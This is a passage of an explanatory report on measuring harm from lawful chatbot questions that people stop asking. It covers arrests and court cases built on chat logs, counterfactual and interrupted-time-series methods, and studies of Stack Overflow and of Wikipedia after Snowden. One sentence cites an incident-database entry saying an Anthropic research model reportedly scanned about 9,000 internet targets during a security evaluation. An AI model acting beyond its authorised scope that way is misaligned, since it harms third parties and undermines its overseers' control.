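# Measuring AI harms that appear only as behaviour people stop doing

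## What a suppressed action is and why harm records miss it

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful behaviour because they fear being watched, judged or punished. The phrase comes from American free-speech law, where it describes rules that frighten people out of saying things the rules do not forbid. Researchers have since looked for the effect in search queries, encyclopaedia reading and social media posts, often around public revelations of state surveillance, such as the Snowden disclosures of June 2013.

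A suppressed action is a lawful act that a person would have taken but did not take because of the AI system under evaluation. For example, someone worried about a symptom may decide not to ask a chatbot about it, and an employee who knows that software scans the company's messages may keep an opinion, or a report of wrongdoing, to herself. Suppressed actions leave no incident to record, so evaluators have to infer them. Few studies have examined AI systems directly, so evaluators usually have to borrow methods from research on surveillance, search engines and speech.

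### An arrest in Florida, and chat logs in court

In late September 2026, sheriff's deputies in Lee County, Florida, arrested a woman over messages she had allegedly typed to Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that she wrote early on 26 September that she would shoot up the sheriff's office, and the next night that she had got a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) cites the arrest report as saying that Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, which were sent to a team of human reviewers because of their severity, and that the reviewers contacted law enforcement. Court records list a felony charge, punishable in Florida by up to 15 years in prison. The sheriff said she had told investigators that she uses AI like a "diary".

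Nearly all of this comes from the arrest report and the sheriff. WINK News, a local broadcaster, first reported the story on 30 September, and technology sites followed in early October. Anthropic had not confirmed the case by 5 October, according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026). Its stated policy allows it to share personal data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property.

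In an earlier case, Anthropic did confirm what it had done. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a user who claimed in August to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company called the San Francisco police and banned the account, and a spokesperson told a local paper that the safeguards process had worked as intended. The man said he had been joking, and the police had not arrested him as of 4 September.

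The wider practice is better documented. In a Washington Post investigation, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years. Several of the users had threatened nobody. One was a teenager suing social media companies, whose defence lawyers put the teenager's intimate conversations with ChatGPT into the public record. Another was Bradley Heppner, a financial executive under investigation for fraud, who had asked Claude about possible defence strategies. A federal judge in New York ruled in February 2026 that prosecutors could read the exchange. The count of 12 is a minimum, because police and litigants need not present in court everything they obtain. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to government agencies in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier.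 It would not tell the Post how often it had reported users to the police on its own initiative.

### Deterred threats and lawful silence

If news of the Florida arrest stops somebody from typing a threat to shoot people, the system has worked as its makers and the sheriff want. Threatening a mass shooting in writing is a crime in Florida, and an evaluator who recorded the missing threat as a harm would be misclassifying a success. But the news also reaches people who make no threats. Sheriff Carmine Marceno's statement that users should understand they are "never truly anonymous" went out to everyone who uses a chatbot, including people who write to one about their anger or their divorce.

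Reuters reported in April, in a story carried by beSpacific's *Major law firms are warning clients* (2026), that some American attorneys now give clients a similar warning not to treat chatbots as trusted confidants, and that the New York ruling had made this advice more urgent. The law is unsettled. Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (2026) reports that in the same month as the Heppner ruling, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT queries of a civil litigant who was acting without a lawyer. A person with a legal problem therefore cannot be sure who will later read what they ask a chatbot. The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* advises ordinary readers on what to hold back. This coverage shows that lawful users are hearing the warning, but not how many heed it, because it includes no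 count of people who stopped asking.

The two groups are hard to separate cleanly. The San Francisco user's message may have been a bad joke, and bad jokes are often lawful. A student in Missouri, after damaging 17 cars in a car park, asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know it was him. Asking that question is legal even though smashing cars is a crime, so a future vandal who has read about the case and keeps quiet has suppressed a lawful act that few people would miss. Keeping quiet can also plainly benefit the user. The Post's guide advises against giving a chatbot passwords or a Social Security number, and a defendant may be better off discussing his strategy with a lawyer. Somebody therefore has to decide which suppressed actions were worth having before a count of them can be used to judge harm.

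### Seventy missing questions

Suppose that in one month 1,000 people would have asked a chatbot whether their medicine can cause suicidal thoughts. (All the figures in this example are invented.) A story about chat logs in court runs in the first week, and 930 of them ask. The number of suppressed actions is the gap between what people would have done and what they did:

suppressed actions = 1,000 − 930 = 70, or 7 per cent.

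Suppose also that the chatbot answers all 930 questions well. The company's incident log for the month is correctly empty, because nothing went wrong in any conversation that took place.

Public incident databases have the same gap, because they collect events. The AI Incident Database, a catalogue of AI failures, lists each case with a date and the number of reports about it. One entry, dated 30 July 2026, concerns an Anthropic research model that reportedly scanned about 9,000 internet targets during a security evaluation. The 70 missing questions would not appear in the database, because they have no date and nobody wrote about them.

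The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that covers a wider range of events. The OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) classes OpenAI's report of a man to the FBI as an incident, even though the entry describes the harm as averted by that report. The OECD's *Private ChatGPT Conversations Used as Evidence in US Court Cases* (2026) is closer to the subject of this report. It treats the use of chat logs in court as an incident, and lists privacy violations, legal penalties and effects on mental health. The entries are machine-written and do not represent the OECD's official views, but they fairly illustrate what such a record can contain. Everyone harmed in them had typed something. The entries leave out people who saw the same news and typed nothing, even though the monitor logged the event that may have deterred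 them.

Complaints also miss these cases. To complain, one of the 70 would have to notice that she had held back, blame the chatbot company, and then tell that company the question she had not trusted it with.

Benchmarks and pre-release tests cannot detect the 70. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers, so its builders have already chosen what to ask. In pre-release testing, professional testers ask the system everything they can think of, and they have no reason to fear an arrest or a subpoena. The system also has no ordinary users yet, so there are no news stories about them. The model in the example may give identical answers before and after the story runs. The story changes what people believe will happen to their words, and no test of the model's answers can detect that change.

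That leaves the company's own usage logs. They contain 930 questions, which is half of what the subtraction needs.

### Estimating a number nobody observes

The other half, the 1,000, is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the system or event. Nobody can observe it, so an evaluator has to estimate it. The obvious method, comparing with the period before, can get even the direction of the effect wrong. Say that chatbot use was already growing and that users asked the question 800 times in the month before the story. The 930 is then a rise of 16 per cent, and an evaluator who overlooked the growth might conclude that the story frightened nobody.

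A comparison group of people, places or topics that the event did not reach can help estimate the counterfactual for those it did reach. Suppose the press in a neighbouring country ignored the story, and users there asked the same question 25 per cent more often in the second month than in the first. Applying that growth to the exposed country gives 800 × 1.25 = 1,000 expected questions, 70 more than users there actually asked. This estimate assumes that questions would have grown at the same rate in both countries had the story never run, which no one can check directly.

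That assumption fails mainly because of confounding. A confounder affects the outcome and is also associated with exposure to the event, so its effect looks like the event's. If the company put a warning label on medical answers in the exposed country in the same week, the label may account for some of the 70. Comparing individuals introduces a different confounder, because people who follow news about chatbots and the courts may already be warier of technology, and so would have asked fewer sensitive questions even without the coverage.

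Chance also affects the counts. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a procedure that would include the true value in about 95 per cent of many repeated studies. If monthly counts vary as independent random events do, the variance of a count is about equal to its size. If the growth rate is also treated as known exactly, as it nearly would be with a very large comparison group, the standard error of the gap is the square root of 930 + 1.25² × 800, or about 47. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 70, from roughly −22 to 162. It includes zero, so the data are compatible with no suppression. With ten times as many questions, the gap is 700 and the interval runs from about 411 to 989, so the same 7 per cent loss can be distinguished from chance. The interval accounts only for chance, however, and even a narrow one from a huge dataset can be far from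 the true value if the estimate is confounded.

### From awareness to silence

The story suppresses those 70 questions only if each person is aware that someone may see what she types, expects a consequence, and decides that the question is not worth the risk.

Surveillance does not suppress people's behaviour if they are unaware of it. The lawyer for the teenager in the social media case told the Post that a boy of fifteen may type things into a chatbot without realising that they could end up in an expert's report. The teenager was exposed, but he had not held back. Conversely, a user who wrongly believes that the police read every chat has the same reason to keep quiet as one who is right.

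The consequence people expect is also a matter of belief. Twelve known court cases in two years is a tiny number compared with the millions of questions Americans ask chatbots every day. OpenAI says that it goes to the police when a reviewer finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and a question about side effects falls far below that threshold. But few users know the wording, and it is less conclusive than it seems. Brinsa objects that Anthropic's policies cover what the company may do but not who decides, how fast or against what threshold. The American Prospect quotes Anthropic telling The Wall Street Journal that it tracks concerning behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process", which might make a nervous reader wonder about old messages as well as new ones.

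Scholars disagree about what drives the final decision not to act. The standard legal account goes back to a 1978 article by the American law professor Frederick Schauer. Penney's *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022) summarises it as the view that people are chilled when fear of a legal threat or harm deters them from a lawful activity. Schauer built on rational choice and deterrence theory, in which people weigh what they might lose and avoid conduct close to the legal limit. Later writers kept the idea of deterrence but included fear of privacy harms as well as fear of punishment.

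Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, finds this "narrow and empirically weak" and argues that it cannot explain chilling effects in many settings. In his account, which he has since expanded into a book, the main force is social conformity. People who are unsure of their situation follow what they take to be the norm. As well as staying silent, they say and do things they otherwise would not have, to fit in. On this view, a chatbot user who thinks a stranger may review her chats may ask the question a respectable person would ask, even if she does not fear prosecution.

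The two accounts imply different remedies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that conversations with chatbots should have the same kind of legal protection as conversations with a doctor or lawyer. If people keep quiet because they fear legal harm, they should start asking most of the missing questions again under such a law. But if the cause is conformity, many questions would stay missing for as long as users thought that company staff might read and judge them.

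Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, stay closer to Schauer and model the decision formally. Each person has a desired level of dissent δ, between 0 and 1, and chooses how much of it to express. An authority, which can be a government, company or platform, has a tolerance τ, below which it punishes nothing. Its severity ψ is the size of the punishment, and its surveillance ν is the chance that it notices even the mildest act. Stronger dissent is easier to notice, so the chance of detecting someone who expresses all of her desired dissent is ν + (1 − ν)δ. Each person also has a boldness β, the weight she gives to acting as she wishes.

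Take first a punishment that is the same for every infraction. People whose desired dissent is within the tolerance say what they like. Anyone above it either speaks her mind or retreats to exactly τ. Speaking out is worth β(δ − τ) to her and carries an expected punishment of severity times the chance of detection, so she defies the authority only if

β(δ − τ) > ψ[ν + (1 − ν)δ].

Because δ cannot exceed 1, this condition can hold only if β > ψ/(1 − τ). A person whose boldness is less than the punishment's severity will therefore always censor herself, however strongly she feels.

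For example, suppose tolerance is 0.2, severity is 1, and a person has boldness 2 and desired dissent 0.65. With surveillance at 0.5, the benefit of speaking out is 0.9 and the expected punishment is 0.825, so she speaks. With surveillance at 0.9, the expected punishment rises to 0.965, so she reduces her dissent to the tolerated level of 0.2. The results also hold when people have only noisy estimates of the authority's settings, so a news story that changes her estimate can silence her even if actual surveillance hasn't changed.

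In the model, an authority that tolerates no dissent, observes everything and threatens a severe enough punishment gets total silence without ever punishing anyone, so a log of punishments would be empty when suppression was complete. Suppression can also develop gradually, leaving no single date for an evaluator to look up. In one simulated run with 100,000 people, Daymude and colleagues let an authority adjust its policy in small steps. It came to permit everything early on, then gradually tightened, and the strongest dissenters at first gave up only a little at a time.

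The model is theoretical and concerns dissent against an authority, and asking a question about medicine is not dissent. We also can't tell from a falling count which account is right. The model's designers cite the drop in visits to privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles after June 2013 to illustrate their result, but Penney, who measured that drop, attributes chilling to conformity.

The model and Penney's theory both predict that people may change what they say instead of falling silent. In the model, the most determined dissenters often tone down their speech when punishment grows with the offence and surveillance is imperfect. Penney expects people to reshape their speech towards the norm. Some of the 930 questions that did arrive may therefore have been toned down. If a user wanted to ask about her own suicidal thoughts but instead asked whether the medicine has "any side effects on mood",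 the log would include her question but not show what she had wanted to ask.

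## Choosing what to count: opportunities, substitutes and missing users

### From an absence to a rate

People ask fewer questions about a medicine when fewer of them take it. In the invented example of the medicine and suicidal thoughts, the estimate of 1,000 expected questions was based on growth in a neighbouring country. Suppose doctors in the exposed country had meanwhile begun to prescribe something else, so that 46,500 patients were taking the medicine instead of the 50,000 assumed in the estimate. If 2 per cent of patients ask, the expected number is 930. The log contains 930 questions, so the estimate of suppressed actions falls from 70 to zero.

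An evaluator therefore needs an opportunity count, meaning the number of occasions on which people could have acted. Dividing actions by opportunities gives a rate, and

suppressed actions = opportunities × (expected rate − observed rate).

The expected rate is still a counterfactual, which evaluators usually estimate from the period before the event. The opportunity count is observable, but it has to come from a source that the fear does not affect. Pharmacy records would work, because people who read about chat logs in court still collect their prescriptions. If evaluators instead counted patients who mention the medicine to the chatbot, fear would reduce both the numerator and the denominator, and the rate might look steady. Research on whistleblowing divides reports by observed wrongdoing for the same reason.

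### Emergency calls and gunshots

The best worked example comes from policing. One study found that Black neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made fewer calls to 911, the American emergency number, after the police beating of Frank Jude, while another found no effect. A fall in calls can mean that residents have given up on the police, or that they have less crime to report. *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-profile Acts of Police Violence* (Ang, Bencsik and colleagues, 2023) tried to separate these explanations by dividing the number of calls by the number of gunshots. More than 100 American cities have microphones that detect and locate gunfire, and these record a shot whether or not anyone calls the police.

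The team collected 12.1 million calls and 55,523 detected shots from 13 cities for 2020, when a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. They kept only calls from neighbourhoods that the microphones covered, and excluded New Year and the Fourth of July because of fireworks. In the weeks after the murder, calls fell by nearly 25 per cent while detected shots more than doubled, so calls per shot fell by more than half. Over the 73 days on either side of the murder, the simplest estimate is a drop of 95 calls per shot, compared with an average of 151. With controls for recent values, existing trends, time spent at home during the pandemic and the previous year's calls, the estimated drops range from 46 to 65 calls per shot.

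These figures probably overstate how far people's willingness to report gunfire fell. Over the year the cities received about 218 calls for every detected shot, so nearly all the calls concerned something else. If gunfire doubled and residents went on reporting burglaries, fights and shots as before, calls per shot would drop by almost half even though nobody had become less willing to call. The numerator and the denominator have to refer to the same occasions. When Ang and colleagues counted only calls about shots fired, the ratio fell by 0.23 against an average of 1.03, or 22 per cent. When they added automated burglar and bank alarms to the denominator, as a rough count of property crime, the fall was 31 per cent. They prefer the broad measure because cities label their calls inconsistently and because people may keep reporting gunfire but stop reporting lesser crimes. Those are fair reasons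 to collect it, but 22 per cent is the better guide to what happened to gunfire reports.

Even the narrower ratio doesn't measure the share of shots that people report, because several neighbours may call about the same shot and some shots may prompt no calls. According to *Is Gun Violence Contagious?* (2016), sensors record two to four times as many incidents as appear in 911 systems.

The method also assumes that the microphones' errors did not change when the event occurred. Evaluations that Ang and colleagues cite found that the microphones detected between 80 and 99.6 per cent of shots. But *Police Behavior Patterns Through Radio Analysis* (2026) cites Julie Lee's 2024 review of Boston police records, which found that nearly 70 per cent of alerts led to dead ends. If the microphones miss one shot in five both before and after the event, every ratio is too high by the same proportion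 and the percentage change is still right. But an error that grows in the same week as the event looks just like suppression, and fireworks, which can be mistaken for gunfire, were common in the United States in the summer of 2020. Ang and colleagues therefore replaced detected shots with deaths and injuries from gunfire. The ratio still fell by about 75 per cent of its average, though this test again used all 911 calls in the numerator.

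Police officers generate some calls themselves, during traffic stops for example, and may have made fewer stops after the protests, but leaving those calls out made little difference. To find out why people stopped calling, the team used the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks victims whether they told the police and, if not, why. On average, victims left 8.4 per cent of incidents unreported because they mistrusted the police, and after the murder this rose by about 1.5 percentage points. The share they left unreported as private or minor matters hardly changed. However, the mistrust category combines victims who feared harassment with victims who thought the police would be inefficient or uninterested, and only fear counts as a chilling effect. Figures on chatbot use can combine different motives in the same way, since people also stop asking when they find the answers useless.

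Floyd's murder was an exceptionally large shock. Ang and colleagues found no drop in calls per shot after five less publicised police killings. Mikdash and Zaiour (2023), whom they cite, estimated crime and crime reporting separately and found that police shootings in Minneapolis reduced reports of gunfire nearby by only 1 to 2 per cent. An evaluator needs far more data to detect an effect of that size than to detect a fall of a fifth.

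### Searches that moved to DuckDuckGo

A rate can fall because people have taken their questions somewhere the evaluator does not measure, which is called displacement. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises its privacy, was such a place in June 2013, when Edward Snowden exposed the American surveillance programme PRISM. *Chilling effects and the stock market response to the Snowden revelations* (Rosso, Nasir and Farhadloo, 2020) examined DuckDuckGo's weekly traffic from January 2012 to December 2015 and found a strong increase with a break in June 2013. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, by Festic, Büchi and colleagues, reviews earlier research and lists this increase as a chilling effect.

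The increase suggests that the news changed what some people did. But somebody who types a question into DuckDuckGo instead of Google has still asked it. An evaluator with access only to Google's records would count that question as suppressed when the user had only switched search engines.

DuckDuckGo's growth was tiny compared with Google's search volume. Search Engine Land's *Duck Duck Go's Post-PRISM Growth* reports that DuckDuckGo handled about 60 million searches a month worldwide before the news and was on course for 90 million afterwards, while Google handled 13.3 billion in the United States alone. Displacement was too small to matter for searches as a whole, but it could matter for sensitive ones. If, for illustration, 1 per cent of Google's American searches were sensitive and these fell by 5 per cent, Google would lose under 7 million searches a month, and all of them could be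 among DuckDuckGo's extra 30 million. An evaluator would need figures by topic from both search engines to find out whether sensitive searches had moved.

The totals depend on what DuckDuckGo counts. According to The Next Web's *Google alternative DuckDuckGo hit nearly 3.1M queries yesterday* (2013), the record of 3,095,907 searches on 17 June excluded 18.9 million requests made through the company's interface for other software and about half a million from bots. Publicity, as well as fear, could explain the rise, because it can bring in people who are merely curious. gHacks' *DuckDuckGo's traffic surges after PRISM news* reports that, on its traffic page, the company credited a Bloomberg TV interview on 10 June.

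Preibusch, in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, looked for protective behaviour in a much wider population. The study covered American searches on Microsoft's Bing, users of Tor (a network that conceals who is visiting which site), users of Anonymox (a browser add-on with a similar purpose), and a worldwide sample of Internet Explorer users who had agreed to share their data. The baseline was the three weeks before the revelations. Bing users' interest in the word "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the first week. By comparison, the birth of Prince George in July raised searches for the royal baby by 1.5 points in a day. Tor use rose by up to 10 per cent, and by at most 15,000 users, but only in weeks three to five. Anonymox more than doubled its users over 2013, but Preibusch found no spike from the news after allowing for that trend. The share of Internet Explorer users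 who opened their privacy settings rose by up to 2.8 percentage points, though some may not have changed them. Preibusch found no sustained growth in the use of privacy tools over 30 weeks.

The two studies are compatible. A small search engine can grow by half by gaining too few people to be noticeable among Bing's users. Preibusch measured whether people took up privacy tools, but a person can stop making sensitive searches without installing anything. If hardly anyone moved to those tools, a fall in sensitive searches elsewhere is harder to explain as displacement to them. Preibusch's result is therefore weak evidence against large-scale displacement, and gives little indication of whether people stopped making sensitive searches.

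A chatbot user can switch to a rival company's chatbot or to a model running on her own computer, which need not send her questions to anyone. Running a model locally leaves no traffic figures, so the evaluator would have to ask people whether they do this.

### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Weekly posts on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, fell from around 60,000 to 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared the site with four others whose users were less able to turn to ChatGPT instead. Two were Russian and Chinese programming forums, because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in those countries, and two were mathematics forums, because the free version was then poor at mathematics. Relative to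 these forums, posting on Stack Overflow was 15 per cent lower on average over the six months, and about 25 per cent lower by the end. For questions alone, the average fall was 10 per cent, and the statistical evidence was weaker.

Programmers would have written these missing Stack Overflow posts if ChatGPT had not existed, so the posts are literally suppressed actions. But they are poor evidence of a chilling effect, because the obvious explanation is substitution, meaning that the programmers had another way to get an answer. The public still lost something, because answers that anyone could have read on Stack Overflow are now in private chats.

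The pattern of a fall helps to tell substitution from fear. Substitution should reduce a behaviour most where the substitute works best, whereas fear should reduce it most on sensitive topics, and researchers can ask people to rate how sensitive a topic is. On Stack Overflow, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found larger falls for widely used programming languages, on which ChatGPT had more training data. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that basic questions fell from 33 per cent of all Python questions to under 7 per cent within three years. The decline in easy questions was concentrated in subjects with plenty of existing material. Sharma and Li, whose research is described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, found 13.4 per cent fewer questions on existing topics after ChatGPT's launch, but 3.9 per cent more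 that combined topics in new ways. Fear does not easily explain these patterns, because programmers have no obvious reason to be more afraid of asking about a common loop than about an obscure database.

The decline was not limited to beginners' questions, however. In del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' data, first-time posters cut back by about 8 per cent relative to the comparison sites, users with between 1 and 100 earlier posts by about 22 per cent, and those with more than 100 by about 15 per cent.

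None of these studies counts how often programmers ran into a problem worth asking about. *Coding Alone?* comes closer by comparing the output of developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with their public reviews, comments and mentions. For the same people, the link between the two weakened over time. Output can serve as a rough count of opportunities, because developers who still produce code presumably still run into problems. A lack of problems is therefore a poor explanation for their participating less in public.

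Fear may still have contributed to Stack Overflow's decline. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) notes that the site was known for hostile moderation long before ChatGPT. In one sample of 968 posts by new users, 49 per cent were closed, ignored or given negative scores without explanation. A programmer who dreaded that treatment may have put up with it only until she had somewhere else to ask. Both the fear and the substitute would then have led her to stop posting, and a count of posts cannot separate their effects.

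By July 2026 the site was receiving 1,442 questions a month, down from 207,204 in its busiest month, March 2014. Annual questions fell from 2.18 million in 2016 to 1.34 million in 2022, so ChatGPT accelerated a decline that was already under way. Nobody could repeat the 2024 comparison on today's data. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose not to extend it beyond May 2023 because good models had become available in Russia and China and had improved at mathematics, so the comparison sites were no longer a reliable baseline.

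A category's share can also rise while its count falls. Han and colleagues report that advanced questions grew from 15 to 54 per cent of Python questions. If the same shares held across the whole site, the number of advanced questions still fell from about 16,700 a month in 2022 to about 1,800 in December 2025.

The counts for past months also change. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reported 3,862 questions for December 2025. By August 2026 the site's database showed 3,314 for the same month, probably because users and moderators had deleted the rest. Older months have had longer to lose questions, so comparing them with a recent month makes the decline look smaller than it was. An evaluator should save a dated copy of the data soon after each month ends.

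### What a chatbot's logs can reveal

The simplest measure a chatbot company can extract from its conversations is each topic's share of the total, but an evaluator also needs the counts. Suppose people keep asking 1,000 health questions a month while total conversations grow from 100,000 to 125,000 because many programmers have signed up. The health share falls from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent, even though nobody is holding back. If a scare instead removes a tenth of the questions on every subject, the shares don't change.

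Logs also preserve wording, so an evaluator might be able to detect questions that users have toned down. The evaluator could track how often people who ask about a medicine mention themselves, name the drug or give the dose. If such details became rarer just after the news about court cases, and only on sensitive topics, that would be a sign of caution. It would not prove harm, since users can sensibly leave out a name or date of birth and still get a good answer.

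Abandoned conversations are harder to interpret. A user who leaves when the chatbot asks her age may have been scared off, or she may already have what she came for. A deleted chat is evidence of second thoughts, but the user has already asked her question. More deletions after a news story would therefore show worry, and perhaps be an early sign that users will start to hold back questions.

A 2024 study by Maaß and colleagues, summarised by Festic and colleagues, examined over 7 million comments on ten public Facebook pages before and after a German law against online hate speech took effect. The share of comments deleted per post rose slightly in the following two months, but there was no further sign of self-censorship in the number or tone of comments. Platforms also delete comments, particularly under such a law, so deletions are evidence about users only if the log records who deleted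 each comment.

All these measures cover only people who typed something. Suppose that each of the 1,000 people in the medicine example would have asked one question, but the 70 most worried closed their accounts instead. The log now contains 930 questions from 930 people, which is still one each, so the rate per active user doesn't change. To avoid missing the people who left, the evaluator has to define the group before the story runs and keep everyone in the denominator.

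Usage logs miss people who would have opened an account but did not. About 10 per cent of the world's adults were using ChatGPT by July 2025, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). The rest include people who distrust chatbots and people who have no use for one, and the logs do not distinguish between the two groups.

### Topic statistics and who can use them

Reading users' conversations to learn whether they fear being read could make the problem worse. Companies have therefore built tools that report what people talk about without showing analysts the conversations. Anthropic described one in *Clio* (2024), and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) explains how it works. A language model first notes what the user wanted from each conversation, leaving out personal details. The software then groups similar requests, summarises each group and discards groups with too few users or conversations (fewer than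 50 conversations, for example). Finally, another model scores each summary for privacy from 1 to 5.

The minimum group size protects people who ask unusual questions, but it also hides rare topics, which may include the ones people are most nervous about. With a threshold of 50, a topic that falls from 60 conversations to 45 disappears from the output, and a reader cannot tell whether it fell by a quarter or to zero.

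*Clio* acknowledges that personal information might survive several stages of the process, and that summaries might reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying anyone in it. *CLIOPATRA* is about extracting private information from this kind of output. *Urania* (2025) points out that Clio and similar tools give no formal privacy guarantee, and offers one based on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single conversation can affect what comes out. Take two collections of conversations, D and D′, that differ by one conversation. For any set S of possible results, a method M must satisfy

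P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ.

When ε and δ are small, a reader of the results can learn very little about whether a particular conversation was in the collection. *CALLIOPE* (2026) applies the same standard to a method that counts keywords and then has a language model propose topics from the most common ones. The guarantee limits what an evaluator can see, because *Urania* releases only keywords that several conversations share, so rare subjects are left out again. The guarantee also covers only the published statistics, not the original chats that a user worried about a subpoena has in mind.

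OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes the largest analysis of this kind, a study of 1.5 million conversations, published when the service had 700 million weekly users. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues automatically classified a representative sample of conversations and tracked the product's growth up to July 2025. They excluded minors, as the Harvard Gazette notes, so their figures cannot show whether teenagers have become more guarded.

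Outsiders can use such publications to learn roughly what people ask about, but they cannot rerun the analysis around the date of an arrest or a court ruling. For that they would need weekly counts for each topic, with consistent definitions, and the number of active users. They can also use some public collections of real chatbot conversations, as *Urania* does. These are good enough for testing whether software can recognise a vague question or an abandoned conversation, but less suitable for measuring fear, because anyone who knew that strangers would read their chats, and minded, had reason to stay out.

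## Interrupted time series: before and after a known date

If an evaluator knows when a frightening story broke and has monthly counts of the behaviour it might have suppressed, they can compare the counts from before and after the story. Researchers call this an interrupted time series. It needs only totals, so nobody has to read conversations or follow individual users. In its basic form, however, the estimate of what would have happened without the story comes entirely from the earlier counts.

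### Two straight lines

Segmented regression allows for a trend that was already under way by fitting one straight line to the months before the event and another to the months from the event onwards:

Y = b0 + b1 × time + b2 × after + b3 × time since the event + error.

Y is the count for a month, and time numbers the months from the start of the series. "After" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. "Time since the event" is 0 up to and including the month of the event, then rises by 1 a month. The coefficients mean the following:

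- b0 is the level at the start of the series.
- b1 is the monthly trend before the event.
- b2 is the sudden change in level when the event occurs.
- b3 is the change in the monthly trend, so the trend after the event is b1 + b3.

The error is each month's distance from its line. The counterfactual is the pre-event line extended past the event, so the estimated effect k months after the event is b2 + b3 × k.

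Suppose users ask a chatbot about the invented medicine 800 times a month at the start, and 20 times more each month, so the trend line reaches 1,000 in month 10. If a news story about chat logs breaks that month and the new line starts at 930, b2 is −70. If b3 is zero, users ask 70 fewer questions every month from then on than the old trend predicts. If b3 is +10, the gap closes after seven months, so the fright was temporary.

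### Wikipedia and the Snowden disclosures

The Snowden disclosures began on 6 June 2013 with stories in the Guardian and the Washington Post about the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency. They suit an interrupted time series because they came as a surprise and became widely known. In a Pew survey the following year, 87 per cent of American adults had heard at least a little about the government collecting data on calls, emails and other online communications.

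Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, used them to test whether people had become warier of reading about terrorism. He adapted the approach from a study of Google searches and applied it to Wikipedia, which publishes actual view counts. He chose 48 English-language articles that matched the terrorism keywords the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The articles received over 81 million views in the 32 months from January 2012 to August 2014.

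To check that the topics were sensitive, Penney had 415 people recruited online rate them from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.01 for privacy-sensitivity and 2.62 for how likely the raters would be to avoid a topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Both figures are below the midpoint of the scale, partly because the keyword list mixes terms like "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack" with "Nigeria", "pirates" and "nationalism". If fear reduced reading, it should have done so mainly for the more sensitive articles.

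Average monthly views fell 19 per cent, from 2,775,709 before the disclosures to 2,249,095 after them. The regression gives a larger drop. Views had been rising by about 47,000 a month, and in June 2013 they fell 995,085 below that trend, which is about a third of May's total of 2,960,778.

### One article among 48

Two months stood far above the rest, November 2012 and July 2014. In both, Israel was fighting Hamas in Gaza, and readers went to the article on Hamas. It had 928,533 views in the first of those months and 1,220,490 in the second, compared with an average of 71,912 in the other thirty. Penney ran the regression again without the article:

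| | All 48 articles | Without "Hamas" |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly trend before June 2013 | +47,038 | +41,421 |
| Drop in June 2013 | −995,085 | −693,617 |
| Change in monthly trend | −35,518 | −67,513 |
| Monthly trend afterwards | +11,521 | −26,092 |

The drop in June remains, at about 24 per cent of May's views, but the later trend changes direction. Views were slowly recovering with the article included, and the change in trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). When the article was left out, views were still falling more than a year later. Penney's suggestion of a long-term and possibly permanent chilling effect therefore depends on excluding one of the 48 articles.

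The arithmetic of a fitted line explains why one article matters so much. A month's pull on the slope is its excess, times its distance from the middle of the segment, divided by the sum of all the squared distances. The segment after the disclosures has 15 months, and July 2014 is the fourteenth, six places from the middle. The Hamas article was about 1,149,000 views above its usual level that month, so it raised the slope by

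1,149,000 × 6 ÷ 280 ≈ 24,600 views a month,

which is about two thirds of the difference between the two later trends. The same spike in January 2014, in the middle of the segment, would not have tilted the line at all.

Penney had good reasons to remove the article, since the spikes have a known cause unrelated to surveillance, and he reported the results with and without it. However, news of war and terrorism also drove readership of the other 47 articles, so removing only one news event is a judgement, and it happens to favour the finding of a lasting effect.

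The long-term estimate also assumes that interest in terrorism would have kept growing by 41,421 views every month, and there is no reason to expect that. On this assumption, the regression without Hamas estimates that 693,617 views were missing in June 2013, about 1.1 million in December and about 1.6 million in August 2014, with a total of about 17.5 million over the 15 months. By August 2014 the counterfactual line had passed 3.6 million views a month, so the model implies that fear was suppressing about 45 per cent of reading on these subjects. The sudden drop in the first month depends much less on extending the line, so it is more credible than the long-term estimate.

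### Months that resemble their neighbours

Ordinary regression treats each month's error as independent of the others. In practice, a month in which people read more than expected about terrorism tends to follow another such month, because news stories run on. Statisticians call this autocorrelation. A simple version is

error this month = ρ × error last month + new error,

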